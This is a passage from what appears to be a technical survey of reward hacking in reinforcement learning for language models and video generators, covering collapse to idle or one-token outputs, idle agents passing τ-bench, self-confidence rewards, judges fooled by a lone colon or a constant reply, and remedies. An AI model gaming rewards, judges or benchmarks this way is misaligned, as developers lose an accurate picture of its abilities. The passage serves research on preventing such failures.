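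On nine benchmarks, the full method raised average performance by 7% to 10% over GRPO and cut tool calls by 18% to 25%, depending on the model. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the reduction came from questions that required searching, where calls fell from 2.87 to 2.08 per question, while calls on mathematics questions stayed at about one. The method also included a new way of weighting tokens, so the gain cannot all be attributed to the penalty.

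### A coding agent that wrote four tokens

A language-model agent can stop acting even when the reward doesn't penalize actions. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes training a 14-billion-parameter model on about 280 tasks from SWE-bench, in which the model must fix real software bugs. The model could issue commands in an isolated copy of the project. It received a reward of 1 if the project's tests passed and 0 otherwise. Within 30 training steps, its entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 and its outputs shrank to about four tokens.

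Verma suggests that the model fell back on a short output that at least didn't make things worse, but the reward didn't favor short failures over long ones, since both earned 0. If every attempt at a task failed, the group gave no training signal. The push toward four tokens must therefore have come from the few groups with mixed results or from noise, and the run had no KL penalty or other term to resist it. Because success was so rare, doing nothing scored nearly as well as the model's best efforts, and the reward did little to reverse the change.

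Over five more versions, Verma added a KL penalty, limits on the updates that reduce entropy most, and a falling learning rate, among other changes. The last version remained stable for 146 steps but did not learn to fix noticeably more bugs. Only about 5% of its attempts passed any test. It also earned partial rewards for things like how many commands it ran and how long its changes were. Verma says these rewarded activity more than repair.

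### When every attempt fails

A small extra reward or penalty can do more harm than no signal. Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, trained models on mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, minus a length penalty of up to 0.3. When all the answers in a group are wrong, the shortest one gets the highest reward. If four wrong answers score −0.30, −0.30, −0.30 and −0.10, GRPO gives the shortest an advantage of +1.73, the same as a single correct answer among four would get without the length penalty.

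In four runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on grade-school problems fell from about 72% to an average of 8%. With a maximum length penalty of 0.5, accuracy fell to zero and the average answer was one token long. This collapse was not an inert optimum as defined here, because the model's average reward before training was at least $0.715 - 0.3 = 0.415$, while a wrong one-token answer earns about 0. Training lowered the average reward because GRPO turned tiny reward differences between failed answers into full-sized updates.

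When Yu did not divide by the standard deviation, accuracy stayed at 72%. Ignoring groups whose answers were all right or all wrong gave 75%. The direction of the extra reward also mattered, since a single run that favoured long answers did not collapse. Unlike a one-token answer, a longer wrong answer still contains an attempt at the problem.

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, reports a similar collapse with a reward for prediction. The agents had to complete household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, and predict what they would observe after each action. Success earned 10 points, while a change in prediction accuracy earned at most 0.1. As in potential-based shaping, the rewards for these changes largely cancelled out over an episode, so the prediction reward could alter the total by no more than 0.1.

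Yet if all attempts in a group earn the same task reward $C$, and attempt $i$ adds a prediction reward $\lambda s_i$, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{(C + \lambda s_i) - (C + \lambda \bar s)}{\lambda\,\sigma_s} = \frac{s_i - \bar s}{\sigma_s}$$

where $\bar s$ and $\sigma_s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $s_i$. The weight $\lambda$ has cancelled, so making it smaller doesn't help. This holds as long as prediction is the main difference between the failed attempts. The agents also paid a small penalty for invalid actions, which could take over if $\lambda$ were tiny.

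All eleven runs that kept this reward and the usual division collapsed. In ALFWorld, the agents' predictions became perfect, their success rate fell to about zero, and they used up all 50 steps of each episode. They had found a dark room, in the sense of a predictable routine that accomplished nothing. These are the results for a 4-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Success rate at the end |
|---|---|
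| Task reward only | 49.5% |
| With prediction reward | 1.0% |
| With prediction reward, leaving out groups that all fail | 39.6% |
| With prediction reward, without the division | 51.6% |
| Task reward only, without the division | 52.6% |

Each figure comes from one run and a small set of test episodes, so the differences among the first row and the last three are less certain than the collapse. Dropping the division prevented the collapse, but the prediction reward still brought no measurable benefit. Dropping the division after a model had collapsed did not reverse the collapse.

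An extra reward can also help in groups where every attempt fails. *Tev* (2026) notes that with a 5% success rate, 44% of groups of 16 contain no success, and the model learns nothing from them. It therefore adds a reward for exact progress toward a known correct final state, and an idle agent makes no such progress. *RLVP* (2026) combines penalties for destructive commands with bonuses for running tests or making measurable progress. With the penalties alone, an idle attempt would earn or tie for the highest reward in a failing group. The bonuses put it below an attempt that gets partway, provided the bonuses track progress more closely than Verma's rewards for activity did.

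### An idle agent on τ-bench

Doing nothing can also earn the best score, or close to it, on tests of trained agents. τ-bench checks the final state of a company's database after an agent has dealt with a customer, so an agent that does nothing can pass whenever the right decision is to refuse the customer's request.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o had passed 35% of the airline tasks. In WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, a language model judge also accepted empty replies when the correct answer was "N/A".

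The idle agent would also have beaten some much newer models. On 50 airline tasks, the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) recorded 54% for Claude Opus 4.1, 30% for GPT-5 at medium effort, 20% for o3 and 16% for GPT-4.1. The models that scored below the idle agent were not less capable than it, but they attempted the tasks and could lose points by changing a booking they should have left alone.

The overall score also doesn't show how many of the tasks that required action the best agent solved. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 27 tasks, and the idle agent's 38% corresponds to 19. Opus could have solved as few as eight of the 31 tasks that required action, if it passed all 19 that the idle agent passed, or as many as 27, if it failed all 19. Reporting the two kinds of task separately would give the exact number.

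Later versions have corrected many other faults. *SABER* (2025) introduced τ-Bench Verified, which corrects answers and clarifies policies for both the airline and retail tasks. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps 26 of the 50 airline tasks. Its listed reasons for removing the rest include wrong answer keys, ambiguous instructions and impossible dates, but not that an idle agent could pass. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, added a telecom domain in τ²-bench, where the simulated customer must also carry out steps. Sierra later included community corrections to the older tasks in τ³-bench.

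The documentation for EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit, includes a sample τ²-bench task with no expected actions but a written requirement that the agent refuse a cancellation. An agent that returns nothing would fail if the grader enforced this requirement, but could pass if the grader checked only the database.

### Measuring the do-nothing baseline

Developers can check whether inaction scores well by running an idle agent through the same test. The checklist for benchmark developers by Zhu and colleagues includes reporting how trivial agents score. For a language-model agent, this could mean testing an empty reply, a stock refusal and an immediate exit separately, since a grader may treat them differently. For a robot, it means taking no action for a full episode. Repeating one action throughout is also worth testing, because an agent can settle into a routine that accomplishes nothing.

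If the idle agent scores well, the developer can find out why by looking at its results on each task. When it passes a request that any competent agent would turn down, the grader may only need to check the explanation as well. Passing a task that required a change points to a fault in the grader. With an impact penalty, the developer should compare the idle agent with active policies again at each value of $\beta$, since raising $\beta$ lowers the active policies' scores but leaves the idle agent's unchanged.

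Training can produce an idle agent even when doing nothing scores low. Yu's model initially scored well above an empty reply but still collapsed to one-token replies. To detect this risk, a developer can add an empty reply to a group of failed attempts and calculate each one's advantage. Under Yu's length penalty, the empty reply would have had the highest advantage.

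## Rewards for confidence and agreement

Checking an answer automatically requires the correct answer, a set of tests or a proof checker, and many questions have none of these. Some researchers therefore compute the reward from the model being trained, assuming that a model is usually more confident, and more consistent across repeated attempts, when it is right. This reward needs no labels but, like other consistency scores, it can be high even when the answer has nothing to do with the question.

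### What each reward favours

Let $p_t$ be the model's probability distribution for token $t$ of an answer, $y_t$ the token it writes, $T$ the number of tokens and $V$ the size of the vocabulary. $H$ is entropy, and $U$ is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary.

| Reward | Formula | Easy way to raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | $\prod_t p_t(y_t)$ | Write very little |
| Low token entropy | $-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(p_t)$ | Repeat predictable text |
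| Average log-probability | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log p_t(y_t)$ | Repeat predictable text |
| Self-certainty | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}(U \parallel p_t)$ | Push unlikely tokens toward zero probability |
| Majority vote | 1 if the final answer is the most common one, otherwise 0 | Always give the same answer |

The probability of a sequence is the product of its token probabilities, which are at most 1, so it falls as the answer gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer scores 0.35 and a 100-token answer scores 0.00003.

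Averaging over tokens removes this penalty but lets the model raise its reward by padding its answers. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens, and the model's entropy is 1 at 20 of them and 0 at the rest. The average entropy is 0.2. Adding 100 tokens of a phrase that the model is certain to repeat lowers the average to 0.1 without improving the answer.

Self-certainty measures how far each distribution is from uniform, and it has no upper limit. With a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give a self-certainty of 2.08. Cutting each 1% probability to 0.01% raises self-certainty to 5.52, while entropy falls only from 0.17 to 0.003.

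Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) rewards a model for matching its own majority vote. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and each solution that reaches the most common final answer receives a reward of 1. A model that answers "0" to every problem receives the maximum reward because its answers all match. A model that is always right cannot score higher, just as a useful encoder cannot score higher than a constant one.

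### From better reasoning to a single character

These rewards can work well at first. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, replaced the correctness reward in GRPO with self-certainty, a method they call Intuitor. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 7,500 problems from MATH without using the answers:

| Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
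|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% |
| GRPO with correct answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% |
| GRPO with majority votes | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% |
| Intuitor | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% |

Intuitor nearly matched ordinary GRPO in mathematics and outperformed it in programming, which it was not trained on. Random rewards severely damaged the model, so the training procedure alone did not produce the gains.

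The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B initially answered chat prompts with repetitive nonsense and solved 0.2% of the GSM8K problems. Intuitor raised its GSM8K score to 71.1%. But when the researchers rewarded the same model for low entropy, the repetition got worse, and after a few updates the model printed the same character whatever the prompt. A model that is certain of the next character at every step has zero entropy, which earns the highest possible reward. The formula printed for this reward has the opposite sign, which would favour uncertainty, but the description and the result both fit a reward for low entropy.

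The 3-billion-parameter model did not collapse this way. With the entropy reward, it reached about the same peak as with Intuitor, then declined steadily over two passes through the data while its answers grew longer. Rewarding the logarithm of the sequence probability quickly shortened its answers and lowered its accuracy. In a test on the smaller model, dividing that reward by length made the answers too long instead.

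Intuitor computes self-certainty with the current policy. When Zhao and colleagues instead used a frozen copy of the starting model, the policy began appending an already-solved problem to its answers after about 100 updates. This raised its score, but its accuracy collapsed. Freezing the scorer stops the policy from raising its reward through overconfidence alone, but the policy can still write text that is easy for the scorer to predict. Two later methods, Co-rewarding and M-GRPO, use a slowly updated teacher as a compromise between a frozen scorer and the current policy.

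### A rise and then a fall

He and colleagues tested self-generated rewards over longer training. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems and compared rewards based on majority votes among the model's answers with rewards based on correct answers. On three sets of competition problems, the majority-vote rewards at first worked as well or better. With further training, agreement among the model's answers kept rising while accuracy fell.

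They then compared all five rewards in the table above, tuning each separately. Rewarding sequence probability made answers too short, and rewarding either of the two averaged measures, token entropy and log-probability, made them repetitive. Models trained with self-certainty or majority voting declined more slowly and did not collapse within one pass through the data. The researchers also varied the sampling temperature, the KL penalty, the mini-batch size and the number of solutions per problem. Nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. With the most stable combination, the model collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes.

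Their theory explains why agreement keeps rising whether or not the answer is right. Suppose the most common answer has probability $p$, and training maximizes the vote reward minus a KL penalty with weight $\beta$. The best policy then gives that answer a probability $p'$, where

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If $\beta$ is 1 and each round starts from the result of the last, an answer's probability rises from 30% to 54%, 76%, 90% and then 96% over four rounds. Each step of real training moves the probability in the same direction, but by less.

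An experiment that trained the model separately on each of 25 problems for 100 passes, with average log-probability as the reward, supported this. The model's most likely answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only made the model more confident in the answer it already preferred. Self-generated rewards can still raise accuracy on new problems. Training on single problems where the model's preferred answers were mostly wrong corrected its answers to two other problems.

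The timing of collapse depended heavily on the starting model. When rewarded by majority vote, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by about step 200. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned from examples of long reasoning, remained stable throughout. Across seven models, those that collapsed later also gained more from ordinary training with correct answers. He and colleagues propose using the collapse step to choose a model for reinforcement learning, since measuring it takes little compute. Changing the mini-batch size or the number of solutions shifts the step but mostly preserves the ranking of models. Measuring the collapse step requires the correct answers, because it is defined as the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%, although they say it needs no labels.

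Small training sets were an exception. With 32 or 128 problems, accuracy stayed stable for 600 steps, while sets of 512 or more consistently led to reward hacking. Training on 32 problems improved results on other tests even when the problems were chosen because the majority answer was usually wrong. Training on a 40-problem test set also avoided collapse, which supports the original use of TTRL.

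Entropy alone would not have shown this difference, because it can also collapse when the rewards are correct. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for correct answers and found that entropy fell further with less data. It ended at 0.118 with the full set of about 17,000 problems and at 0.024 with 616 similar ones, but average accuracy on mathematics was nearly the same, at 44.1% and 45.1% respectively.

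### The same rewards for writing programs

Voting is harder with programs, because two correct programs can look completely different. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested four rewards for confidence: token entropy, average log-probability, self-certainty, and the average gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens.

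All four rewards produced early gains. Token entropy raised accuracy on LiveCodeBench to 16.6% by step 30, while GRPO with real tests reached 15.4% at step 100. But accuracy under the confidence rewards then levelled off or fell. Self-certainty did worst, with accuracy falling to 9.3% by step 200. Under these rewards, average answer length fell from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049 by step 100, compared with about 5,300 under GRPO.

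All four rewards average over tokens, so a model could raise them either by padding its answers or by dropping uncertain passages. In the earlier example, removing 15 of the 20 uncertain tokens lowers the average entropy from 0.2 to 0.06. A model that starts with thousands of tokens of reasoning has many uncertain passages to drop, which may be why its answers shrank instead of growing.

This study used the same DeepSeek model that stayed stable under majority votes in He and colleagues' experiment, so the starting model alone does not determine whether training will collapse. The reward and the task also matter. Training on just 279 test problems slowed the decline, but self-certainty still fell from 16% to 10%.

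Training briefly on confidence did little harm but brought no clear benefit. A model switched to real tests after 50 steps of self-certainty training reached 15.1%, about the same as a model trained with GRPO from the start. Switching after 105 steps gave only 12.0%.

### Why more problems can make collapse worse

The equation for $p'$ describes one problem at a time. It explains why a model becomes certain of an answer, but not why it gives the same answer to every problem, or why this happens with 512 problems and not with 128. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, attributes both effects to the weights that problems share.

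In Ding's simplest model, each of $N$ problems has two possible answers, plus and minus. The log-odds of answering plus to problem $i$ are

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

where $u_i$ affects only that problem and $v$ shifts every problem toward the same answer, as a general preference for small numbers might. The strength of this coupling is $\lambda$. Each $u_i$ receives only $1/N$ of the training signal, but $v$ receives a contribution from every problem.

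With majority votes among three samples, the average push toward plus on a problem that the model answers with plus with probability $p$ is

$$F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

Suppose half the problems lean toward plus and half toward minus, so that their pushes on $v$ cancel. If chance then shifts all of them slightly toward plus, those leaning toward plus push harder and the others push less, so the shift grows. It grows only while $p$ is between 21% and 79%. Outside that range, the push weakens as the model becomes more certain, and the shift shrinks.

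The outcome is a race between the problems becoming settled separately and the shared shift growing large enough to overturn half of them. Adding problems slows the separate learning but not the shared shift. In simulations, collapse began when

$$\lambda^2 N \ln\frac{F^*}{F_0} \approx 2.6$$

where $F_0$ is the push at the start and $F^* = 0.096$ is the largest possible push. If $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the model starts 62% confident in its preferred answers, the limit is about 500 problems. Its closeness to He and colleagues' threshold is a coincidence, because Ding chose this $\lambda$ and did not measure it in a language model.

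Ding then trained a small Transformer, the type of network used in language models, to judge which of two groups of three digits had the larger sum. The ordinary network often collapsed to one answer for every input, and did so more often as the number of problems grew. A version built so that swapping the two groups always reversed its answer had no shared direction and never collapsed. Adding the shared direction back made it collapse again. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but measurements of the network before training could not reliably predict which runs would fail. For one confident network, the theory predicted no collapse, but 17 of 42 runs collapsed.

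Ding also tested a bonus for using both answers equally often across a batch, much as SwAV balances its clusters. The network stopped giving one fixed answer, but its accuracy still fell to chance because its answers followed a pattern unrelated to the sums.

### How much exploration prevents collapse

Another approach is to keep several answers to each problem alive. Hwang and Hwang calculate how strong such an exploration term has to be. They consider one problem with $n$ possible answers, reward each answer by its current probability $p_i$ (the chance that another sample will agree), and add a pull toward equal probabilities with strength $c$. The logit $z_i$, the number from which the policy computes $p_i$, then changes at the rate

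$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = p_i\Big(p_i - \sum_j p_j^2\Big) + c\Big(\frac{1}{n} - p_i\Big)$$

If the leading answer has probability $M$ and the others share the rest equally, the leader's rate of change simplifies to

$$\frac{dz_{\text{lead}}}{dt} = \Big(M - \frac{1}{n}\Big)\Big(\frac{n}{n-1}M(1-M) - c\Big)$$

The leader therefore gains ground whenever $c$ is less than $\frac{n}{n-1}M(1-M)$. This threshold is $1/n$ when all answers are equally likely, and it rises to a maximum of $\frac{n}{4(n-1)}$ when the leader has half the probability. Hwang and Hwang prove that these two values separate three regimes:

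- If $c < \frac{1}{n}$, only policies that have committed to one answer are stable. For ten answers, this means $c$ below 0.10.
- If $c > \frac{n}{4(n-1)}$, every policy spreads out until all answers are equally likely. For ten answers, this means $c$ above 0.28.
- In between, the result depends on the starting point.

With ten answers, a leading answer that starts at 30% gains probability unless $c$ exceeds $\frac{10}{9}\cdot 0.3\cdot 0.7 = 0.233$. It climbs to about 76% and stops there at $c = 0.20$, but falls back to 10% at $c = 0.25$. Once the leader has half the probability, $c$ must be above 0.28 to stop it from gaining more, so preventing collapse takes less exploration early on.

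These values apply only to that agreement reward. For TTRL's majority vote, with ten answers and groups of 16, the boundaries are 0.363 and 0.766, so a coefficient of 0.30 would spread the policy out under the first reward but let it collapse under the second. This kind of exploration can't correct a wrong majority under either reward, because it treats all answers alike and so never changes their order.

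GRPO adds a complication, because the result depends on whether the exploration term enters before or after the division by the standard deviation. Hwang and Hwang examine a bonus of $-\log(N_a/G)$ for an answer that $N_a$ of the $G$ samples share. Near collapse, a typical group that still gives a signal has $G-1$ copies of the leading answer and one different answer. The leading answer's vote reward is higher by 1, and the rare answer's bonus is higher by $\log(G-1)$. A bonus with coefficient $b$ added before the division therefore favours the rare answer if

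$$b > \frac{1}{\log(G-1)}$$

For groups of eight, the bonus needs a coefficient of 0.514 if it is added before the division. The standard deviation of the vote rewards in such a group is $\sqrt{G-1}/G$, or 0.33, so dividing by it increases the reward gap from 1 to 3.02. A bonus added after the division is not scaled up, so it needs a coefficient of 1.55. When the policy starts with its probability spread over many answers, the vote rewards vary more and the division enlarges the gap less. A bonus added afterwards must then be 2.3 to 3.2 times as large as one added before the division, depending on the group size and the number of possible answers.

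The researchers tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 problems, chosen so that the model's most common answer was wrong on half of them. Without a bonus, the model collapsed to a single answer on 66% to 79% of the problems counted in this measure. A bonus with a coefficient of 0.6 reduced this to at most 2% when added before the division, but left it at 62% to 77% when added after.

The bonus prevented collapse but made single attempts less accurate than training without it. With the bonus, at least one of 32 attempts was correct on 71.0% of problems (pass@32), compared with 56.1% without it. A single attempt was correct 36.5% of the time (pass@1), compared with 48.1% without the bonus and 35.4% before training. The bonus therefore helps only if something else can pick out the correct attempt. When a separate reward model chose among the 32, accuracy was 56.9% with the bonus and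 52.6% without it, but the model before training reached 60.3%.

### Judges that accept almost nothing

A model can also grade its own answers by checking them instead of reporting how confident it is. He et al. tried this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Solutions are hard to find but can be checked with a line of arithmetic. The reward became less accurate around step 200 as the policy exploited the check, but its accuracy then recovered and the model kept improving. Self-checking worked better than rewarding low entropy, although the base model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts.

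A judge can reward replies that contain no answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) studied language models that compare a reply with a reference answer and return "yes" or "no". Many of them often accepted a lone colon, or an opening such as "Thought process:" with nothing after it. The problem was discovered when a training run collapsed and the policy's replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. If a judge accepts such an opening for every question, the opening gets the same reward as a correct solution and is much easier to produce.

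The researchers largely fixed this in their own judge by adding 20,000 training examples, each containing only the first sentence of a solution and labelled as wrong. The new judge almost never accepted the empty replies they tested. This doesn't fix other judges, and a policy in training may still find ways to fool the new one that the examples did not cover.

A constant reply can also win when a judge compares two answers. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Zheng, Pang and colleagues submitted the same text in response to every instruction and achieved an 86.5% length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a widely used chatbot test. The text imitated the format of the judge's own prompt to confuse the comparison, and the researchers had refined it by random search without using the test's instructions. Rewording the judge's prompt and filtering out improbable text did not reliably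 stop it. An empty reply would therefore be too weak a do-nothing baseline for a judge like this one, because finding the best-scoring constant reply may require a search.

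## Remedies that change which output scores best

A reward for agreement can give its highest score to a model that answers "0" to every problem, just as an agreement loss is lowest for a constant encoder. Designers of encoders removed the constant solution by adding terms to the loss. The argument for treating rewards the same way runs as follows:

1. If agreement is all that counts, no encoder does better than a constant one.
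2. A term that costs a constant encoder more than a useful one changes this, if the term has enough weight.
3. A reward with an inert optimum has the same structure, because no output earns more than the inert one.
4. A term that pays useful outputs more than inert ones can therefore remove the inert optimum.
5. The terms that separate useful encoders from constant ones can also separate useful outputs from inert ones.
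6. Each of these remedies therefore has a counterpart in reward design.

Giakoumoglou and colleagues prove the claim about agreement, and the one-weight encoder showed why the weight of the added term matters. For rewards, let $K(\pi)$ be the average value of the added term under policy $\pi$, and let $b$ be its weight. An active policy $\pi$ overtakes the inert policy $\pi_0$ when

$$b\,\big[K(\pi) - K(\pi_0)\big] > J(\pi_0) - J(\pi)$$

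If a frozen clip scores 0, a good moving clip scores −0.3 and the added term gives the moving clip 0.5 more than the frozen one, the term's weight $b$ must be above 0.6 for the moving clip to score higher. If the term gives both clips the same value, no weight is large enough. The inequality also doesn't determine which policy scores best once the inert one no longer does.

The weak point is the fifth step. An encoder's loss compares its outputs for a whole batch of images, and those outputs can differ only if the images do. Most rewards, however, score one output at a time, and a policy can vary its outputs at random, even for the same input.

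### Inert outputs as negative examples

The most direct remedy is to include inert outputs in the reward model's training data and label them as bad. For example, a frozen clip is ranked below the original, and an empty reply is marked wrong.

A reward model's negatives are particular inert outputs, which someone has to think of or find. Contrastive learning doesn't require this step, because its negatives come from the ordinary training data. In SimCLR, they are other images from the same batch, and they give a high loss to any encoder that outputs the same vector for every image, whatever that vector is.

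A reward model can learn to reject some kinds of bad output it wasn't trained on. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) left the empty openings they used for testing out of their 20,000 negative examples, and the new judge still rejected nearly all of those openings. Li and colleagues' motion-aware reward model agreed with most human raters on 90% and 93% of comparisons with the two kinds of slowed clip it had trained on, but on only 77% when the altered clip had motion from another video.

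Software can also search for negatives. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) trains a second language model on reversed preference labels, so that it tends to write bad answers. The reward model then steers this second model toward answers that the reward model overrates, which become candidate training examples. *SHIFT* (2026) updates a video reward model adversarially while the generator trains, so the reward model can respond to new kinds of output as they appear. Both methods reduce the need to predict failures in advance, but a search finds only the kinds of failure that its generator can produce.

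A closer counterpart to contrastive learning would take an answer and score it against other prompts. If $x_1, \dots, x_K$ are prompts from the same batch, the corrected reward is

$$r(x, y) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r(x_k, y)$$

The correction subtracts the reward an answer earns on other prompts from the reward it earns on its own. A stock reply that earns 0.9 on every prompt therefore gets 0, while an answer that earns 0.8 on its own prompt and 0.1 on the others gets 0.7. This doesn't require knowing the stock reply's wording, but it works only if the reward depends on the prompt. With a classifier that scores only the answer for harmful content, every answer would get a corrected reward of 0. The correction also doesn't penalize a motionless video of a horse, because the video fits its own prompt and no other.

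### Rewards for pointless activity

A reward model trained to reject still clips may start to reward any movement, so Li and colleagues also trained theirs to reject shaken clips.

The same problem arises when a designer rewards activity directly. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a football-playing agent that gets a bonus for touching the ball. The agent might learn to touch the ball, move away and touch it again, without trying to win.

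*ScalePRM* (2025) reports that models writing out mathematical solutions in steps used too many steps under one reward and too few under another. When 40% of the reward came from the average score of the steps, models split simple operations into needless sub-steps. If seven of ten steps are correct, the average is 0.7, and adding 20 trivial but correct steps raises it to 27/30, or 0.9. Under another version, which divided the number of correct steps by the total, models put the entire solution into one step and scored 1/1. The designers counted steps as a sign of careful reasoning, but training changed the count in whichever direction raised the reward.

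### What a floor on activity does

VICReg's variance floor pays an encoder to vary its outputs up to a set level. A similar floor for a single output would pay for activity up to a threshold. Let $m \ge 0$ be the amount of activity, such as the motion in a clip. Each unit costs $a$, because moving gives a weak generator more chances to make mistakes, and earns a bonus of $b$ until the activity reaches the floor $\tau$:

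$$S(m) = -a\,m + b\,\min(m, \tau)$$

Below the floor, each extra unit changes the score by $b - a$. Above it, each extra unit costs $a$. The best amount of activity is therefore

- 0 if $b < a$,
- $\tau$ if $b > a$,
- anything from 0 to $\tau$ if $b = a$.

With $a = 1$, $b = 3$ and $\tau = 2$, a still clip scores 0, a clip with 2 units of motion scores 4, and a clip with 5 units scores 1. The floor stops the still clip from scoring best, but the best clip now has exactly 2 units of motion whatever the prompt, even though a galloping horse needs more and a still lake needs less. A larger bonus doesn't help, because it leaves the best amount at $\tau$.

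The result is less abrupt if the cost grows with the square of the motion, as it does under the acceleration penalty that Le and colleagues used. Let $s$ be a clip's speed as a fraction of the correct speed, and let $c$ be the penalty at full speed. The score $-c s^2 + b\min(s, 1)$ is highest at

$$s = \min\Big(1,\; \frac{b}{2c}\Big)$$

Any positive bonus now prevents a complete stop. But with $b = 0.5$, a simple scene with $c = 0.2$ plays at full speed, while a difficult one with $c = 1$ plays at quarter speed, a slowdown that a developer checking only for frozen clips would miss.

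A fixed floor can also create a new inert optimum. *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (2026) rewards an explanation of $n$ words with $\min(n/50, 1)$, plus the share of words that are distinct and a bonus of 0.3 for sentence-ending punctuation. It deducts 0.3 from replies of fewer than five words. Without the two length terms, one word and a full stop would earn the maximum reward. The length terms require a longer reply, but the formula never uses the question, so the same paragraph of 50 different words, ending in a full stop, earns the maximum for any question.

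*EmoReward* (2026) replaces the fixed floor with a target for each video, based on how emotionally intense the video should be. It converts the average optical flow $\bar m$ into an activity level $E = 1 - e^{-\bar m/\sigma}$ and compares this with the target $a^*$:

$$s_{\text{motion}} = \lambda\, r_{\text{base}} + (1-\lambda)\big(1 - |E - a^*|\big)$$

The base reward is higher for smooth flow, a steady camera and little flicker, so a still clip scores very high. Suppose $\lambda = 0.5$, a lively clip has an activity level of 0.8 and a base reward of 0.7, and a still clip has a base reward of 1. With a target of 0.8, the lively clip scores 0.85 and the still one 0.60. With a target of 0.1, the lively clip scores 0.50 and the still one 0.95, which is the right order for a calm scene. Without a target, however, *EmoReward* uses the base reward alone, and the still clip scores higher whatever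 the scene.

The gate in *PhysForce* also adapts to each input, because it compares a clip with the motion the generator originally produced for the same image. Setting the level correctly requires outside information about how much should happen, such as a requested intensity, a source video or an earlier model's behaviour.

Even a rough reward for motion can help when the other rewards strongly favour stillness. Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching* that rewards for human preference and visual quality can favour nearly static videos. Adding a motion reward, which they call dynamic tracking, raised both the dynamic degree and overall scores on VBench.

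### Scoring sets of outputs

VICReg sets a floor on the spread of a whole batch, without specifying what any one vector should be. The floors above apply to single outputs, so they are not quite equivalent. A true counterpart would score a set of outputs together.

Several recent methods change which output scores best. *Poly-EPO* (2026), for example, uses set reinforcement learning, in which the policy produces several outputs for a prompt and a function $f$ gives the whole set one reward. Every output in the set receives the same learning signal, which is the set's reward minus a baseline. This suits goals that only a group can meet, such as covering different approaches to a problem, but a poor output gets as much credit as the good ones in its set.

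*SPIRAL* (2026) assigns credit more finely by scoring many subsets of the outputs. It subtracts the average score from each subset's score, then credits each output with the average result of the subsets that contain it. Suppose the policy writes three stock refusals and one correct answer, and a pair earns 1 if it contains a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Three of the six possible pairs contain the correct answer, so the average score is 0.5. After subtraction, those three pairs get +0.5 and the other three get −0.5. The correct answer belongs only to successful pairs, so it gets +0.5. Each refusal belongs to one successful pair and two failed ones, so it gets about −0.17.

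*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) keeps a reward for each output but makes it depend on the others. Its method, DARLING, multiplies an output's quality by its normalized difference from the rest of the group:

$$r_i = r(x, y_i)\cdot \text{Norm}\big(\text{Div}(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_n)\big)$$

The method multiplies an answer's quality by how much it differs from the other answers, so an unusual answer of zero quality earns nothing, as does a good answer that duplicates all the others. The method also omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which the researchers say amplifies noise in rewards of this kind.

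*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) trains the model to list $K$ candidate answers in a single output, and the reward counts how many are in a known set of correct ones. A separate format reward requires the candidates to differ, so the model cannot fill the list with one answer. Because all the candidates are in one output, the method can use an ordinary reward for single outputs, but someone has to supply the correct answers.

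These methods all compare outputs for the same prompt, whereas VICReg's variance floor compares outputs for different images. For two views of the same image, VICReg reduces variety, because its agreement term pulls the two vectors together. Encouraging variety within a prompt is a remedy for mode collapse and entropy collapse. It would penalize repeating one refusal, but a policy could satisfy a crude measure of diversity by wording the same refusal in many ways, and it could use the same set of refusals for every prompt.

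Like GRPO and DINO's centering, set-level rewards provide no learning signal when all the outputs are identical. Every subset of a prompt's outputs then has the same score, so an inert policy can persist even though it scores badly.

### Making the output depend on the input

To penalize a stock reply, a set-level reward has to compare outputs across prompts, but rewarding variety alone is not enough. An ordinary encoder always gives the same image the same vector, so differences across a batch must come from the images. A language model samples its words, so it could pick one of a thousand stock replies at random, and its outputs would vary a great deal without depending on the prompts.

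Mutual information allows for this. If $X$ is the input and $Y$ the output,

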